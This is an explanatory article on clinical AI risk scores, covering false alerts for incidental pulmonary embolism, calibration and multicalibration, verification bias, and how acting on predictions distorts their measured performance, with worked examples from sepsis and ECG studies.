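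But software that finds more clots can also raise many false alarms. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (Miao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study from a cancer centre in which the AI raised 104 alerts. Only 36 were correct, although the software's specificity was 97.7%. The study included 3,047 patients, according to Silverberg's news report for the Radiological Society of North America. Only 37 of them had a clot, and the AI found all but one. Because about 3,010 patients had no clot, wrongly flagging 2.3% of them produced 68 false alerts, nearly twice the number of correct ones.

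Miao and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the rarity of clots, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because other programs have done much better where clots were about as rare. The table also includes Wiklund's study and one described in AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm can help in incidental detection of PE*.

| Study | Base rate | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts per 1,000 scans or patients |
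|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues (cancer centre) | 1.2% | 97.7% | 35% | 22 |
| AuntMinnie | 1.3% | 99.6% | 74% | 4 |
| Wiklund and colleagues | 4.0% | 99.8% | 96% | 2 |

The first two studies had almost the same base rate, and their specificities differed by only two percentage points, but the first had about five times as many false alerts. When a condition is rare, a buyer should compare the false-positive rates, 2.3% and 0.4%, because the specificities, 97.7% and 99.6%, sound almost identical.

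Blurring from movement accounted for 32% of the false alerts at the cancer centre, and lymph nodes for 16%. Cancer scans are also often timed to show the organs clearly rather than the lung arteries, which makes clots harder for both software and radiologists to see.

A false alert about a clot usually does less harm than a false alert from an AI-ECG. The radiologist can check it by looking at the same scan again, whereas a doctor who gets an AI-ECG alert has to order an echocardiogram. The main drawbacks are the time it takes the radiologist and the risk of alert fatigue. Harm is more likely if the radiologist wrongly agrees with the software, since the patient may then start taking a blood thinner for a clot that isn't there.

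### Whether small clots need treatment

Even when an alert is correct, it can be hard to decide whether to treat the clot. Many people with cancer already bleed easily, so a blood thinner is especially risky for them. A large clot usually justifies that risk, but a very small one may not.

Clots AI finds on routine scans tend to be small. Abed, Brandstetter and Hergan (2025), in *Correlating Patient Symptoms and CT Morphology in AI-Detected Incidental Pulmonary Embolisms*, ran software on 13,603 scans, and a radiologist confirmed 41 clots. Of the 25 patients with cancer, 20 had clots only in the segmental arteries, which are smaller branches. Two of the 25 had symptoms, and in one of them the symptoms had another possible cause.

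In the threshold formula, the benefit (B) of treating a small clot that causes no symptoms may be much lower than for the clots doctors studied in the past, while the harm (H) is the same or higher. Treatment might therefore do more harm than good even when a clot is certainly present.

Miao and colleagues found no study showing that treating clots found by AI helps patients live longer or prevents further clots. They therefore advise against starting a blood thinner based on an AI alert alone, and recommend weighing symptoms, the size of the clot and the risk of bleeding. Small clots may still be harmful. Studies have linked untreated clots in people with cancer to worse outcomes, but sicker patients may be more likely both to have clots and to die.

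One way to study the question is to run AI on old scans, find patients whose clots nobody reported, and see what happened to them without treatment. Aidoc's *Natural history of untreated acute pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer* describes a Mayo Clinic study that did this with scans from 2019. Wiklund and colleagues found that radiologists are more likely to miss small clots, so comparing these patients with treated ones would not be entirely fair. A trial that randomly assigned patients with small clots to treatment or monitoring would give a clearer answer.

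Without that answer, it is also hard to judge the value of a faster diagnosis. At one cancer centre, software moved scans with suspected clots to the top of the radiologists' worklist. Diagnostic Imaging's *Emerging AI Tool Improves Worklist Triage and CT Detection of Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* reports that the median time to detect a clot and notify someone fell from several days to one hour. That could save the life of a patient with a large clot, but a patient with a tiny one may only start an unnecessary drug sooner.

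### Calcium on old chest scans

AI can also search scans that doctors read years ago. Many chest CT scans show calcium in the arteries of the heart, a sign of artery disease, but doctors often don't act on it. Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce the risk of heart attack in many people with these deposits.

NOTIFY-1, a randomized project at Stanford that Sandhu and colleagues published in 2023, tested whether telling people about the calcium would change their care. The team used software to look for calcium on chest scans taken from 2014 to 2019 of patients who had no known artery disease and had never been prescribed a statin. A radiologist checked each finding, and 173 patients entered the trial. The team notified half of the patients and their primary care clinicians, and included a picture of the calcium and the guideline advice on statins.

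| Within six months | Notified | Not notified |
|---|---|---|
| Statin prescription | 51% | 7% |
| Test for coronary artery disease | 15% | 2% |

A single notification had a very large effect on statin prescriptions, compared with the modest effect of EAGLE's repeated emails on echocardiograms. This could be because the radiologist had already confirmed the finding, the patients also knew about it, and prescribing a statin is easier than arranging a scan.

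The notifications also led to about 13 more heart tests per 100 patients, or roughly one for every three or four extra statin prescriptions. The guideline advice in the notification was about statins, so doctors or patients probably chose the tests themselves. Some tests may have been sensible, for example if a patient mentioned chest pain. But in people without symptoms, a heart test can start the kind of cascade that followed ECGs before cataract surgery. NOTIFY-1 was too small and too short to show whether the statins prevented heart attacks or the tests helped anyone.

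## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves out

Several products in these trials, including Transpara and the liver software in DULCE, produce scores that are not probabilities. Calibration can convert these scores to probabilities, but its guarantee covers only decisions based on the score alone.

### Acting on the score alone

Write Y = 1 for a patient who has the condition and b for a value of the score. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every b,

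P(Y = 1 | score = b) = b

In words, of all the patients who score 0.3, exactly 30% are ill, and the same goes for every other value.

Suppose a doctor knows nothing about her patients except their scores. She then has to treat all patients with the same score alike. On average, acting on them does more good than harm exactly when their score is above Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, H / (H + B), where B is the benefit of needed action and H is the harm of needless action. So no rule that uses only the score can do better than acting at every score above the threshold and at none below it.

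A score can also be useful without being perfectly calibrated. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit as

net benefit = share flagged × (positive predictive value − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Using the score is therefore better than acting on nobody if the share of flagged patients who are ill is above the threshold. By a similar argument, it is better than acting on everybody if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below it. In the test of the Tempus software, 38% of flagged patients and about 2% of unflagged patients had a low ejection fraction. For patients like those, following the alerts is better than scanning nobody or everybody if the threshold for a scan is between 2% and 38%, even though the score is uncalibrated.

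A calibrated score passes both tests at every threshold. If each flagged patient's risk is at or above the threshold, the average of those risks must be too. Hoessly adds that this holds only in expectation, so a calibrated score can still fail a test by chance in a particular group of patients.

### What miscalibration costs

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts heart attacks but gives probabilities 20 times too low. A patient whose real risk is 40% hears that it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment.

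Scores that are too high cause needless action. Suppose a doctor acts when a patient's risk is at least 25%, and the software shows 30% for 100 patients of whom only 15 are ill. A 25% threshold means accepting up to three needless actions for each ill patient found, or 45 for these 15. The doctor acts on all 100 patients, so 85 of the actions are needless.

Whether overestimation or underestimation is worse depends on the threshold. According to Hoessly, overestimation is most likely to make a score worse than acting on nobody when the threshold is above the base rate. Underestimation is most likely to make it worse than acting on everybody when the threshold is below the base rate. In the clinic where 2% of patients have a low ejection fraction, a doctor who accepts nine needless scans to find one case has a threshold of 10%. That is above the base rate, so overestimation is the bigger danger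 there.

Errors close to the decision threshold do the most damage, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* points out. If the threshold is 25%, showing a risk of 90% when it should be 70% doesn't change the decision, but showing 30% when it should be 20% does. A miscalibrated score may lead to better decisions than treating everyone or treating no one and still fall well short of what it could achieve. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite an example in which correcting such a model could have substantially improved its net benefit.

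Patients also make plans based on these numbers. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that overestimates the chance of a live birth after IVF and so gives false hope to couples already under stress.

### When a higher score should lead to less action

A doctor usually knows things about the patient that the software does not, and wants to weigh the score against her own suspicion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) studied this situation mathematically in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

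They assume that the doctor follows a rule that seems sensible. If she would act on one patient, she would also act on any other patient for whom the score and her own suspicion are both at least as high. They call such a rule monotone. They prove that in some populations every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule, even though the score is perfectly calibrated and patients who worry the doctor more really are at higher risk.

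An invented example with 800 patients and a 25% threshold shows how this can happen.

| Score | Doctor's suspicion | Patients | Ill | Share ill | Worth acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 200 | 70 | 35% | Yes |
| 0.4 | High | 200 | 90 | 45% | Yes |
| 0.6 | Low | 100 | 15 | 15% | No |
| 0.6 | High | 300 | 225 | 75% | Yes |

The score is calibrated, because 160 of the 400 patients who score 0.4 are ill, as are 240 of the 400 who score 0.6. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 28% of her low-suspicion patients are ill, compared with 63% of her high-suspicion patients. Yet among the low-suspicion patients, she should act on those who score 0.4 and not on those who score 0.6.

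Few doctors would think of doing that, but the pattern could easily arise if, for example, the software gives a high score because of an old abnormality that a cardiologist has already investigated. Most patients with a high score and low suspicion would then have a harmless explanation for their score.

The next table compares the best rule with every other monotone rule except the one that acts on nobody. Net benefit is the number of ill patients found minus one third of the number of needless actions.

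| Whom the doctor acts on | Ill patients found | Needless actions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except low suspicion at 0.6 (not monotone) | 385 | 315 | 280 |
| Everyone | 400 | 400 | 267 |
| High suspicion at either score | 315 | 185 | 253 |
| Everyone except low suspicion at 0.4 | 330 | 270 | 240 |
| High suspicion at 0.6 only | 225 | 75 | 200 |
| Everyone at 0.6 | 240 | 160 | 187 |

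Under a monotone rule, the doctor never acts less often on a higher score, and the best such rule is to act on everyone. She would do the same using the score alone, because 0.4 and 0.6 are both above 25%. Her own judgement carries real information, but it doesn't improve her decisions here unless she is willing to break the monotone rule.

The loss also appears only when the threshold is between 15% and 35%, the risks of the two low-suspicion groups. At 40%, for example, the best rule is to act only on the high-suspicion patients, and that rule is monotone.

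Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this can happen even when the score equals the true probability of disease given everything the software can see, so improving the software in the usual ways would not rule it out. Calibration averages over patients whom the doctor suspects of disease to different degrees. Even if higher scores mean higher risk on average, among patients the doctor suspects equally, those with higher scores can be less likely to have the disease.

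Their theorem proves that such populations exist, but not that they are common in hospitals. Their use of "rational" for a decision maker who follows a monotone rule is also open to objection, because a doctor who had the first table would be right to break the rule. The result is about doctors who have never seen such a table for their own patients, but that is the normal situation.

### Human-alignment

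Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, human-alignment, under which the true risk never falls when the AI's confidence, the clinician's confidence or both rise. The example fails this requirement because the risk among low-suspicion patients falls from 35% to 15% as the AI's confidence rises. The maximum alignment error is the largest such fall, here 20 percentage points.

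If alignment is perfect, some monotone rule is as good as the best rule of any kind. If the score violates alignment by at most α, the best monotone rule loses no more than

α × (B + 1.5 × H)

per patient. (The full definition of α also allows for setting aside a small share of patients at each level of suspicion.)

The guarantee is loose. In the example, α is 0.2 and B is three times H, so the formula allows a loss of 0.9 × H per patient, or the equivalent of 720 needless actions across 800 patients. The actual loss is equivalent to 40. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as alignment improves, but a hospital could not use it to predict the loss from its doctors' decisions.

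### Calibrating within each level of suspicion

One way to get alignment is multicalibration, which computer scientists developed to make predictions fair to different groups of people. It requires a score to be calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the score will be aligned if the cases are grouped by the clinician's level of confidence.

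In the example, the software would replace its scores of 40% and 60% with 35% and 15% for the low-suspicion patients and with 45% and 75% for the high-suspicion patients. A doctor who acted on scores above 25% would then make the right decision in all four groups.

To set this up, a hospital would ask doctors to record their suspicion before seeing the score, and then wait for the outcomes. It would divide the patients by level of suspicion and sort each group by score into bins of equal size. For each new patient, the software would then show the share of patients in the matching bin who turned out to be ill.

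Checking calibration at each level of suspicion takes a lot of data, because the hospital would need a separate calibration curve for each level. The suggested minimum for one curve is 200 patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital would need about 10,000 patients to find 200. Halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as many patients.

Doctors also differ in what they mean by "suspicious". *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared phrases in radiologists' reports, such as "likely", with how often the finding was present. The match varied considerably across radiologists and diseases. A table that pools all doctors may therefore be wrong for each of them, and a separate table for each doctor would need more cases than most doctors see.

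The score on the screen would already include the doctor's own opinion. If she sees 45% and raises it because the patient worries her, she counts her suspicion twice. Radiologists already tend to double count with ordinary scores.

### A card game with 703 players

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested alignment with an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their answers.

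The AI was calibrated by design. It showed each probability for two kinds of card pile, one with more red cards than the probability implied and one with fewer, so the probability was right on average.

To vary the alignment, the researchers changed which cards the players saw. For one group, they skewed the visible cards towards the AI's number, so that a pile with more reds than that number implied appeared to have fewer than it did. They skewed the cards the other way for a second group and did not skew them for a third. A fourth group saw cards skewed as in the first, but with an AI multicalibrated using data from 302 other players. The table gives the calibration errors from the preprint by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025). Calibration error here is the average gap between the AI's number and the actual frequency of red.

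| Group | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Cards skewed towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Same, with multicalibrated AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Cards skewed away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Cards not skewed | 0.06 | 0.055 |

Among the three groups with the original AI, the least aligned group had the lowest calibration error. Anyone checking only calibration would have wrongly concluded that this group was the best served.

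When players' first guess was wrong for the pile, those in the two better-aligned groups ended on the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. When their first guess was right, players in the better-aligned groups kept it one or two percentage points less often.

The 15-point difference probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the groups saw different cards. In the least aligned group, the visible cards pushed players towards the AI's number, so the AI tended to share their mistakes and could rarely correct them. The same problem arises when a radiologist and an AI both mistake an old scar for pneumonia. The best result any monotone rule could have achieved was also almost the same in every group, so the theorem explains little of the gap.

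Comparing the first and fourth groups is fairer, because both saw cards skewed in the same way and only the AI's numbers differed. Multicalibration helped by about two points whether players' initial guesses were right or wrong, but the evidence was strong only when they were right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain with more calibration data, but no one has shown this yet, so the best current estimate of the benefit is small.

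### Learning when to trust the score

Doctors might work out for themselves when to trust a score, given enough patients. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, ask how much a decision maker loses along the way, compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Suppose there are h levels of human confidence, s levels of AI confidence and T decisions. For any method of learning, there are situations in which the total loss grows at least as fast as

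√(h × s × T)

With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps the loss to the order of

√(h × T × log T)

and the number of AI confidence levels no longer matters. Without alignment, a doctor with four levels of suspicion and a score with ten levels has 40 combinations to learn separately. With alignment, she only needs to learn four cutoffs, one for each level of suspicion.

The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on recorded data from the card game and an earlier experiment with members of the public. Although alignment was never perfect, algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster in every case except a task about guessing people's incomes, in which the AI was badly aligned.

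These tests involved no human learners, and the theory assumes that decision makers always find out whether they were right. Doctors sometimes do, such as when a laboratory result arrives after they start an antibiotic. But as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge, a doctor can see whether a treatment helps only if the patient gets it. Similarly, a doctor who dismisses an AI-ECG alert may never learn the patient's ejection fraction.

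### Wrong numbers that help

If people use calibrated numbers badly, a deliberately wrong number might lead them to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice presented as an AI's, and could then move the slider. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

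In a first round, people moved the slider only about half the time. The researchers modelled this behaviour to find the distortion of the advice that should most improve the final answers. That distortion made the advice look more confident than it was. New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated advice, and accuracy was higher with the exaggerated advice in nearly all the tasks. For British participants, who did two of the tasks, the exaggerated advice raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

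Exaggeration worked because the advice was better than people's own judgment, and they had been ignoring much of it. Radiologists also give AI too little weight, but correcting for that would take far more exaggeration. At the weight Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a radiologist would multiply the odds of disease by four only if the software presented its evidence as about 200 times more common in ill patients than in healthy ones. A colleague who took that number at face value would greatly overestimate the odds of disease.

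The method is also a poor fit for medical thresholds. It pushes every probability away from 50%, which helps when choosing the likelier of two answers, but doctors often act on risks well below 50%. One version of the formula would turn a 30% risk into 14%, so a patient who should be scanned at a 25% threshold would not be. Vodrahalli and colleagues state that the method is not suitable for practical use, that it can mislead people and that they did not test it on clinicians.

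Another experiment found the opposite distortion useful. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after practising with an AI that was 94% accurate. Some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw recalibrated probabilities, or only its yes/no answers. In a final test without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before. Their calibration error fell by about a third, mainly because they gave fewer answers near 0% and 100%. Their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did.

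The most useful distortion depends on the purpose. Overconfident advice led people to follow a good adviser, while people given underconfident advice learned to be less sure of themselves. The second finding also complicates multicalibration, because if using an AI changes how confident doctors are without it, a table of their suspicions from last year may be out of date.

None of these experiments tested clinicians, and the evidence from clinicians is indirect. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those whose confidence was closer to their real accuracy gained more from using it. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), confident answers were more accurate than unconfident ones by 16 percentage points without AI support and by 33 points with it. Both results suggest that the clinician's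 confidence matters, but neither study varied alignment. A first step would be to measure alignment in Agarwal's data, which include probabilities from both radiologists and the AI for the same X-rays. A trial could then show doctors either an ordinary score or a multicalibrated one and compare their decisions.

### Right overall, wrong for some patients

A calibrated score can hide differences between groups of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients score 20% and 200 of them are ill, so the score is calibrated. Half belong to a group in which 30% are ill, and half to a group in which 10% are. A doctor who scans only above a 25% risk will scan none of them, although the first group should be scanned. A doctor with a 15% threshold will scan all of them, including the second group, who don't need it. Hoessly confirms that the guarantee covers only the population as a whole. Within a subgroup, a calibrated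 score can do worse than treating everyone or no one.

Multicalibration can also help when the groups are defined by sex, age or ethnicity. But separately checking every combination of two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups would give a hospital 40 groups, many with very few patients. The hospital also has to know which groups to check, and it can't check a characteristic that nobody records. Many hospitals don't yet check at all. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, which examined a tool in use at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, notes that only a few studies have assessed such models after deployment.

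Similarly, a score calibrated for one hospital's patients may not be calibrated for another's. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’* describes a model that predicts surgical complications. After recalibration, its average predictions at outside hospitals were almost exactly right. But for two of its three outcomes, the calibration slope was between 0.48 and 0.88. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.48, two patients whose predicted odds differ ninefold have actual odds that differ about threefold.

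The usual response is to recalibrate the model on local patients, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend. They describe a model for blocked heart arteries that was developed on a group of patients in which 31% had the disease. In Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had it, the model's risk estimates were too high, although the higher prevalence would suggest they'd be too low. Refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

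Swaminathan and colleagues object to recalibrating a model without finding out why it was wrong. A cancer model might seem miscalibrated at one hospital because the pathologists there grade tumours differently. If they are about to adopt the more common method, recalibrating would fit the model to a practice that is about to end, and the original version would soon be better. Finding the cause can sometimes help other hospitals too. For example, researchers ask every patient about family history of prostate cancer, while clinicians tend to note it only when it is striking, so the same entry in a record indicates a higher risk in ordinary care than in research.

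Local recalibration is also impractical for small hospitals. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of those units have fewer than five beds and would never see enough patients to check a sepsis model. But finding the cause of miscalibration also takes expertise and good data, and many of the explanations Swaminathan and colleagues collected are plausible guesses. A large hospital with a clearly miscalibrated score should probably correct it while looking for the cause, and then keep checking. Heart surgeons already do this with their older risk scores, and the developers of some of those scores re-estimate them periodically. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that studies of machine learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

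### Calibrated but uninformative

Score B, in the earlier example with ten patients, gave everyone 20% and was perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score, a common measure of error, makes the difference between calibration and information precise. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

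Resolution measures how far the actual disease rates at different scores spread around the base rate. Higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. The last part of the Brier score is 0.16 for all three scores in that example.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A (ranks perfectly, risks too high) | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Score B (20% for everyone) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
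| Score C (40% or 0%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Score A has the worst Brier score of the three, but recalibration would make it perfect by removing its calibration error. Score B can't be improved without new information. Hoessly likewise writes that miscalibration in prediction models can often be fixed without rebuilding the model, whereas better discrimination usually requires better predictors.

Some current AI models come close to Score B. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in a diagnosis out of five. Across 318 cases, each model's average was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings were nearly the same whether dermatologists found a case easy or hard. The ratings were also miscalibrated, but recalibrating them would only replace one nearly constant number with another. A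 clinic that sent patients to a dermatologist only when the model's confidence was low would miss the difficult cases.

Developers can guard against this by reporting discrimination and net benefit alongside calibration. But these measures don't show what a score adds to what the doctor already knows. If a score is high only for patients the doctor is already worried about, it can do well on every measure without improving any decisions.

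### Risk of disease and benefit from treatment

The probability that a patient is ill, even when correct, is not the probability that acting on it will help. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning*, which covers appendicitis in children, distinguishes calibration from the choice of a threshold and from the clinical consequences of acting. The threshold formula connects them on the assumption that treatment helps every patient with the disease equally, which is often untrue.

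Suppose a drug would lower one patient's risk of dying within a year from 40% to 38%, and another's from 10% to 5%. If the drug causes harm as bad as death in 3% of the people who take it, it is worth giving only to the second patient. A perfectly calibrated risk score would still rank the first patient higher. In overdiagnosis, the extreme case, treatment brings no benefit.

*Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* argues that an accurate forecast of death is useless unless knowing the risk helps someone decide what to do. The Taiwanese mortality alerts, which came without instructions, are a partial counterexample. A randomized trial showed this, which no study of the score's calibration could have done.

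The alternative is a treatment-effect model, which estimates a patient's risk with and without treatment and reports the difference. The simplest version applies the average relative risk reduction from a trial to the patient's risk. That works if the drug prevents the same share of events in everyone, which isn't true of the two patients above. More complex versions use trial data to estimate which kinds of patients benefit more.

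Checking such a model is much harder than checking a risk score. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so nobody observes the difference treatment makes for one person. Researchers can only take a group with similar predicted benefit and compare those a trial randomly assigned to treatment with those it didn't. They would need about 900 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 20% to 15%, and as many again for every other level of predicted benefit. EAGLE, with 22,641 participants, flagged only about 1,400 people in its two groups combined.

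## How acting on a score distorts the evidence about it

Hospitals usually check a score against their own records. But once doctors see the score, it influences whom they test and treat, which changes what the records contain. Hospitals can then mistake a poor score for a good one, or the reverse.

### Missed cases that nobody finds

Verification bias arises when patients with a positive result are more likely than others to have the test that would confirm it. Suppose an AI-ECG scores 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a low ejection fraction. Doctors scan half of the flagged patients and 17% of the others, roughly the shares in EAGLE.

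| | All patients | Patients who had a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Low ejection fraction, not flagged | 80 | 14 |
| Normal, flagged | 1,372 | 686 |
| Normal, not flagged | 8,428 | 1,433 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 81% |
| Specificity | 86% | 68% |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 8% |

A hospital that counted only patients who had a scan would think the software catches four in five cases, when it catches three in five. That count leaves out the 66 unflagged patients who have the condition but never had a scan. Specificity looks too low because few healthy unflagged patients have a scan.

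The positive predictive value stays accurate only because the example assumes that doctors choose at random which patients in each group to scan. In practice they scan the patients who worry them most, which would uncover more of the missed cases and make the sensitivity less misleading.

### Treatment that makes a good score look wrong

Forecasts have a different problem, because doctors try to prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of deteriorating, and 300 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care. Doctors respond by treating all 1,000, which halves the risk, so only 150 deteriorate. The score now seems twice as high as it should be, although it was right about what would have happened without the extra treatment. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* calls this a particularly difficult issue in keeping models up to date.

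Retraining on the new data can make things worse. The updated model estimates a 15% risk for such patients. If doctors treat only patients with an estimated risk above 20%, they stop treating this group, and 300 in every 1,000 deteriorate again. The next update would raise the estimate back to 30%, and doctors would resume treatment.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated the effect on a published model by altering the records as if doctors had successfully treated more of the flagged patients. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its AUC fell as treatment became more common and more effective. In further simulations, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made the measured sensitivity about 40% too low and the positive predictive value about 65% too low. A hospital might therefore abandon a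 model that was helping patients because its measured performance had fallen.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a related result about calibration. For any group of patients with the same predicted risk, in their simplified setting,

change in event rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment

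If the score was calibrated before doctors used it and still is afterwards, the left side is zero. So either the score changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect on the event. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That is too strong, since a score that led doctors to stop giving a useless drug would leave the event rate unchanged but spare patients the side effects. The result does mean, though, that steady calibration after launch is not by itself a good sign.

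These problems matter less for software that detects an existing disease. An echocardiogram a week after an alert will usually show the same ejection fraction whether or not the patient has started treatment.

### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from the patients with the worst forecasts, because the treatment is scarce or hard to bear. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with a good forecast, those with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.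 The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Patients | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 500 | 200 | 125 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The new policy causes 75 additional deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups. Anyone monitoring the model by its AUC would think the launch had gone well.

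A calibration check would detect a problem here, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survived. But if the hospital then recalibrated the model to predict 25%, its predictions would be accurate again while survival stayed at 25%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens whenever everyone used to get a treatment that helps all patients, and doctors then withdraw it from those with poor forecasts. They also work out what a change in AUC means under other policies:

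| Treated before | Treated after | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The first row describes most alerts that prompt extra treatment. For these alerts, a falling AUC is a good sign. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

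The proofs cover a very simple case, in which the model uses one yes/no feature, doctors follow the threshold strictly, and the mix of patients stays the same. A real hospital could not use the table to work out what is happening with its own model, because the model's AUC might fall for many other reasons. The table does show that a hospital can't tell from the AUC alone whether a model is helping.

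### Survival figures that improve on paper

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with it and 20 die, a death rate of 20%. The hospital then introduces an alert, and doctors who are looking harder also diagnose 60 milder cases. Two of these patients die, as they would have without the diagnosis. The death rate is now 22 out of 160, or 14%, but the alert has saved nobody. (The Korean thyroid figures changed in the opposite direction when doctors stopped finding harmless cancers.)

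Changing only the definition of sepsis can have a similar effect. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied several definitions to the same patients. Under the definition used for US quality reporting, 2,366 patients had sepsis and 21.9% of them died in hospital. Under a broader definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 3,881 had sepsis and 18.7% of them died in hospital.

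This distortion may affect the main evidence that a widely used sepsis alert saves lives. Cull and others reported in 2023 that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff may have been diagnosing milder cases during the same campaign. Assuming 20% of patients died before the alert, milder cases could explain the whole drop only if staff added about 63 of them for every 100 original patients and all 63 survived. That would be a very large increase in diagnoses, but a smaller one could still explain part of the drop.

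Earlier diagnosis can also inflate survival figures. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whether doctors find it at 67 or at 63. If they find it at 63, he counts as a five-year survivor, even though he lives no longer. Counting deaths among everyone admitted or screened, rather than only among those diagnosed, avoids both problems.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

The alert in Cull's study came from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals. Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. An external validation by Wong, Otles and others in 2021 found an AUC of only 0.63. At the threshold they used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

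Even those figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. Their orders for tests and antibiotics go into the record that the model uses to calculate its score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took each patient's highest score up to three different points in time.

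| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A "sign of treatment" was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. So the model mostly identified patients whom doctors were already treating.

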